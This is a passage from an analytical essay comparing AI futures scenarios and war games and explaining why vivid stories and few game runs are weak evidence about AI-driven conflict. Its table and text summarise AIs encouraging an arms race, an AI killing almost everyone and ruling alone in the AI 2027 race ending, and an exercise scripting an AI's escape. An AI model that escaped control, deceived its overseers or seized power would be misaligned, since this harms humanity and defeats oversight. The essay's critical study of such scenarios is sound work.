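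The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, wrote three scenarios for 2050 that are mainly about work. In the first, as described in Glenn's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018), AGI arrives in the 2030s and no single power dominates. China's economy is still stronger than India's, some corporations have outgrown government control, and an online science organisation helps people keep up with new technology without becoming a world government. There is no great-power war, but terrorists using engineered organisms have killed at least 25 million people in 20 years. The second describes a breakdown in which states compete with large corporations, militias and organised crime. In the third, governments prepare early for mass automation, and most people live well without ordinary jobs.

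| Scenario or game | Trigger | Parties | Scale of fighting | Final political order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | America refuses a pause, and AIs encourage an arms race | United States, China and their AIs | Cyberattacks, then an AI kills almost everyone | Rule by one AI |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | China fears a permanent American lead | United States, China and their AIs | Cyberattacks and a bloodless coup | World federation under American control |
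| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Danger of a runaway intelligence explosion | United States and China | The deal is meant to prevent any | Verified agreement, with power spread widely |
| Two Moonshots | Chinese AGI programme, then an American claim to AGI | Advisers to the American president | None, since play ends with advice | Not part of the exercise |
| Intelligence Rising | Race to develop AI | Governments and companies | Depends on the players | Depends on the players, with agreements often fragile |
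| Three worlds of AI prediction | Unequal access to the best predictions | States, blocs or citizens | Little in the first world, rivalry or local turmoil in the others | One dominant state, regional blocs or loosely connected states |
| Millennium Project, first scenario | Spread of AI and engineered organisms | Governments, companies, criminals and terrorists | At least 25 million deaths from bioterrorism | Many powers |

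Scenario writers who expect superintelligence soon also tend to expect political unity soon. In the slowdown ending, a world government forms only a few years after the first superintelligence. In the Millennium Project's first scenario, the world is still divided more than a decade after AGI arrives. The political endings differ mostly because the writers start with different assumptions about how much power AI would give its owner.

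### Why a good story is weak evidence

Added details make a story feel more likely, although they can only lower its probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though a break in relations after an invasion would also have counted for the first group.

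The slowdown ending is open to the same error. It needs at least five things to go right: China waits, sabotage stays limited, the AIs' bargain holds, no nuclear weapon is fired in 2030, and researchers make superintelligence safe. If each had an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five would be only 33 percent. The remaining 67 percent includes many other stories that also avoid war. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They call their task impossible, present the story as one of many, and think that progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

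War games have a different weakness, which is that the players know nobody will die. This could make them reckless, or too careful if colleagues are watching and they want to look responsible. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so there is no simple way to correct for them. Replacing the players with language models doesn't help, since the models' choices have no real consequences either.

The designers also decide what can happen. In RAND's exercises, staff present the players with courses of action, and in its exercise on an AI that controls physical systems, the script included the AI's escape. The American military's Millennium Challenge in 2002 is a famous case of designers overruling a player. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who led the enemy side, sent orders by motorcycle to avoid interception and sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated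 the ships and restricted what he could do next. They had reason to continue because thousands of troops were waiting to train, but the American victory that followed was poor evidence about a real war.

Even a well-designed game provides limited evidence if it is played only a few times. If a game never ended in war in six independent runs, the true rate of war in that game could still be as high as 39 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. With 43 such runs, the upper limit would fall to about 7 percent. But these rates would apply only to one set of rules and one kind of player, and the 43 games of Intelligence Rising were not identical repetitions.

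Repeated games are most useful when the designers change one assumption at a time. In a study published in 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times under different conditions. The invasion usually failed, with heavy losses on all sides, but it did much better if the United States stayed out. The study showed which conditions most affected the result, but not how likely an invasion was, because every game began with one. A similar series on AI could vary how long a lead lasts or whether each side can see the other's data centres.

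*AI 2027* also gives dates, so it can be checked against events more easily than vaguer predictions. In the story, China's leader commits fully to the AI race in mid-2026. In April 2026, however, Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers cared more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching AGI first. The American and Chinese governments also began a dialogue on AI in 2026, while in the story China's approaches to American diplomats still lead nowhere in August 2027. Both differences make the real world look somewhat less dangerous than the fictional one. But the story places the theft of Agent-2, the plan to strike data centres and the refused pause in 2027, so the part that matters most for war cannot be checked yet.
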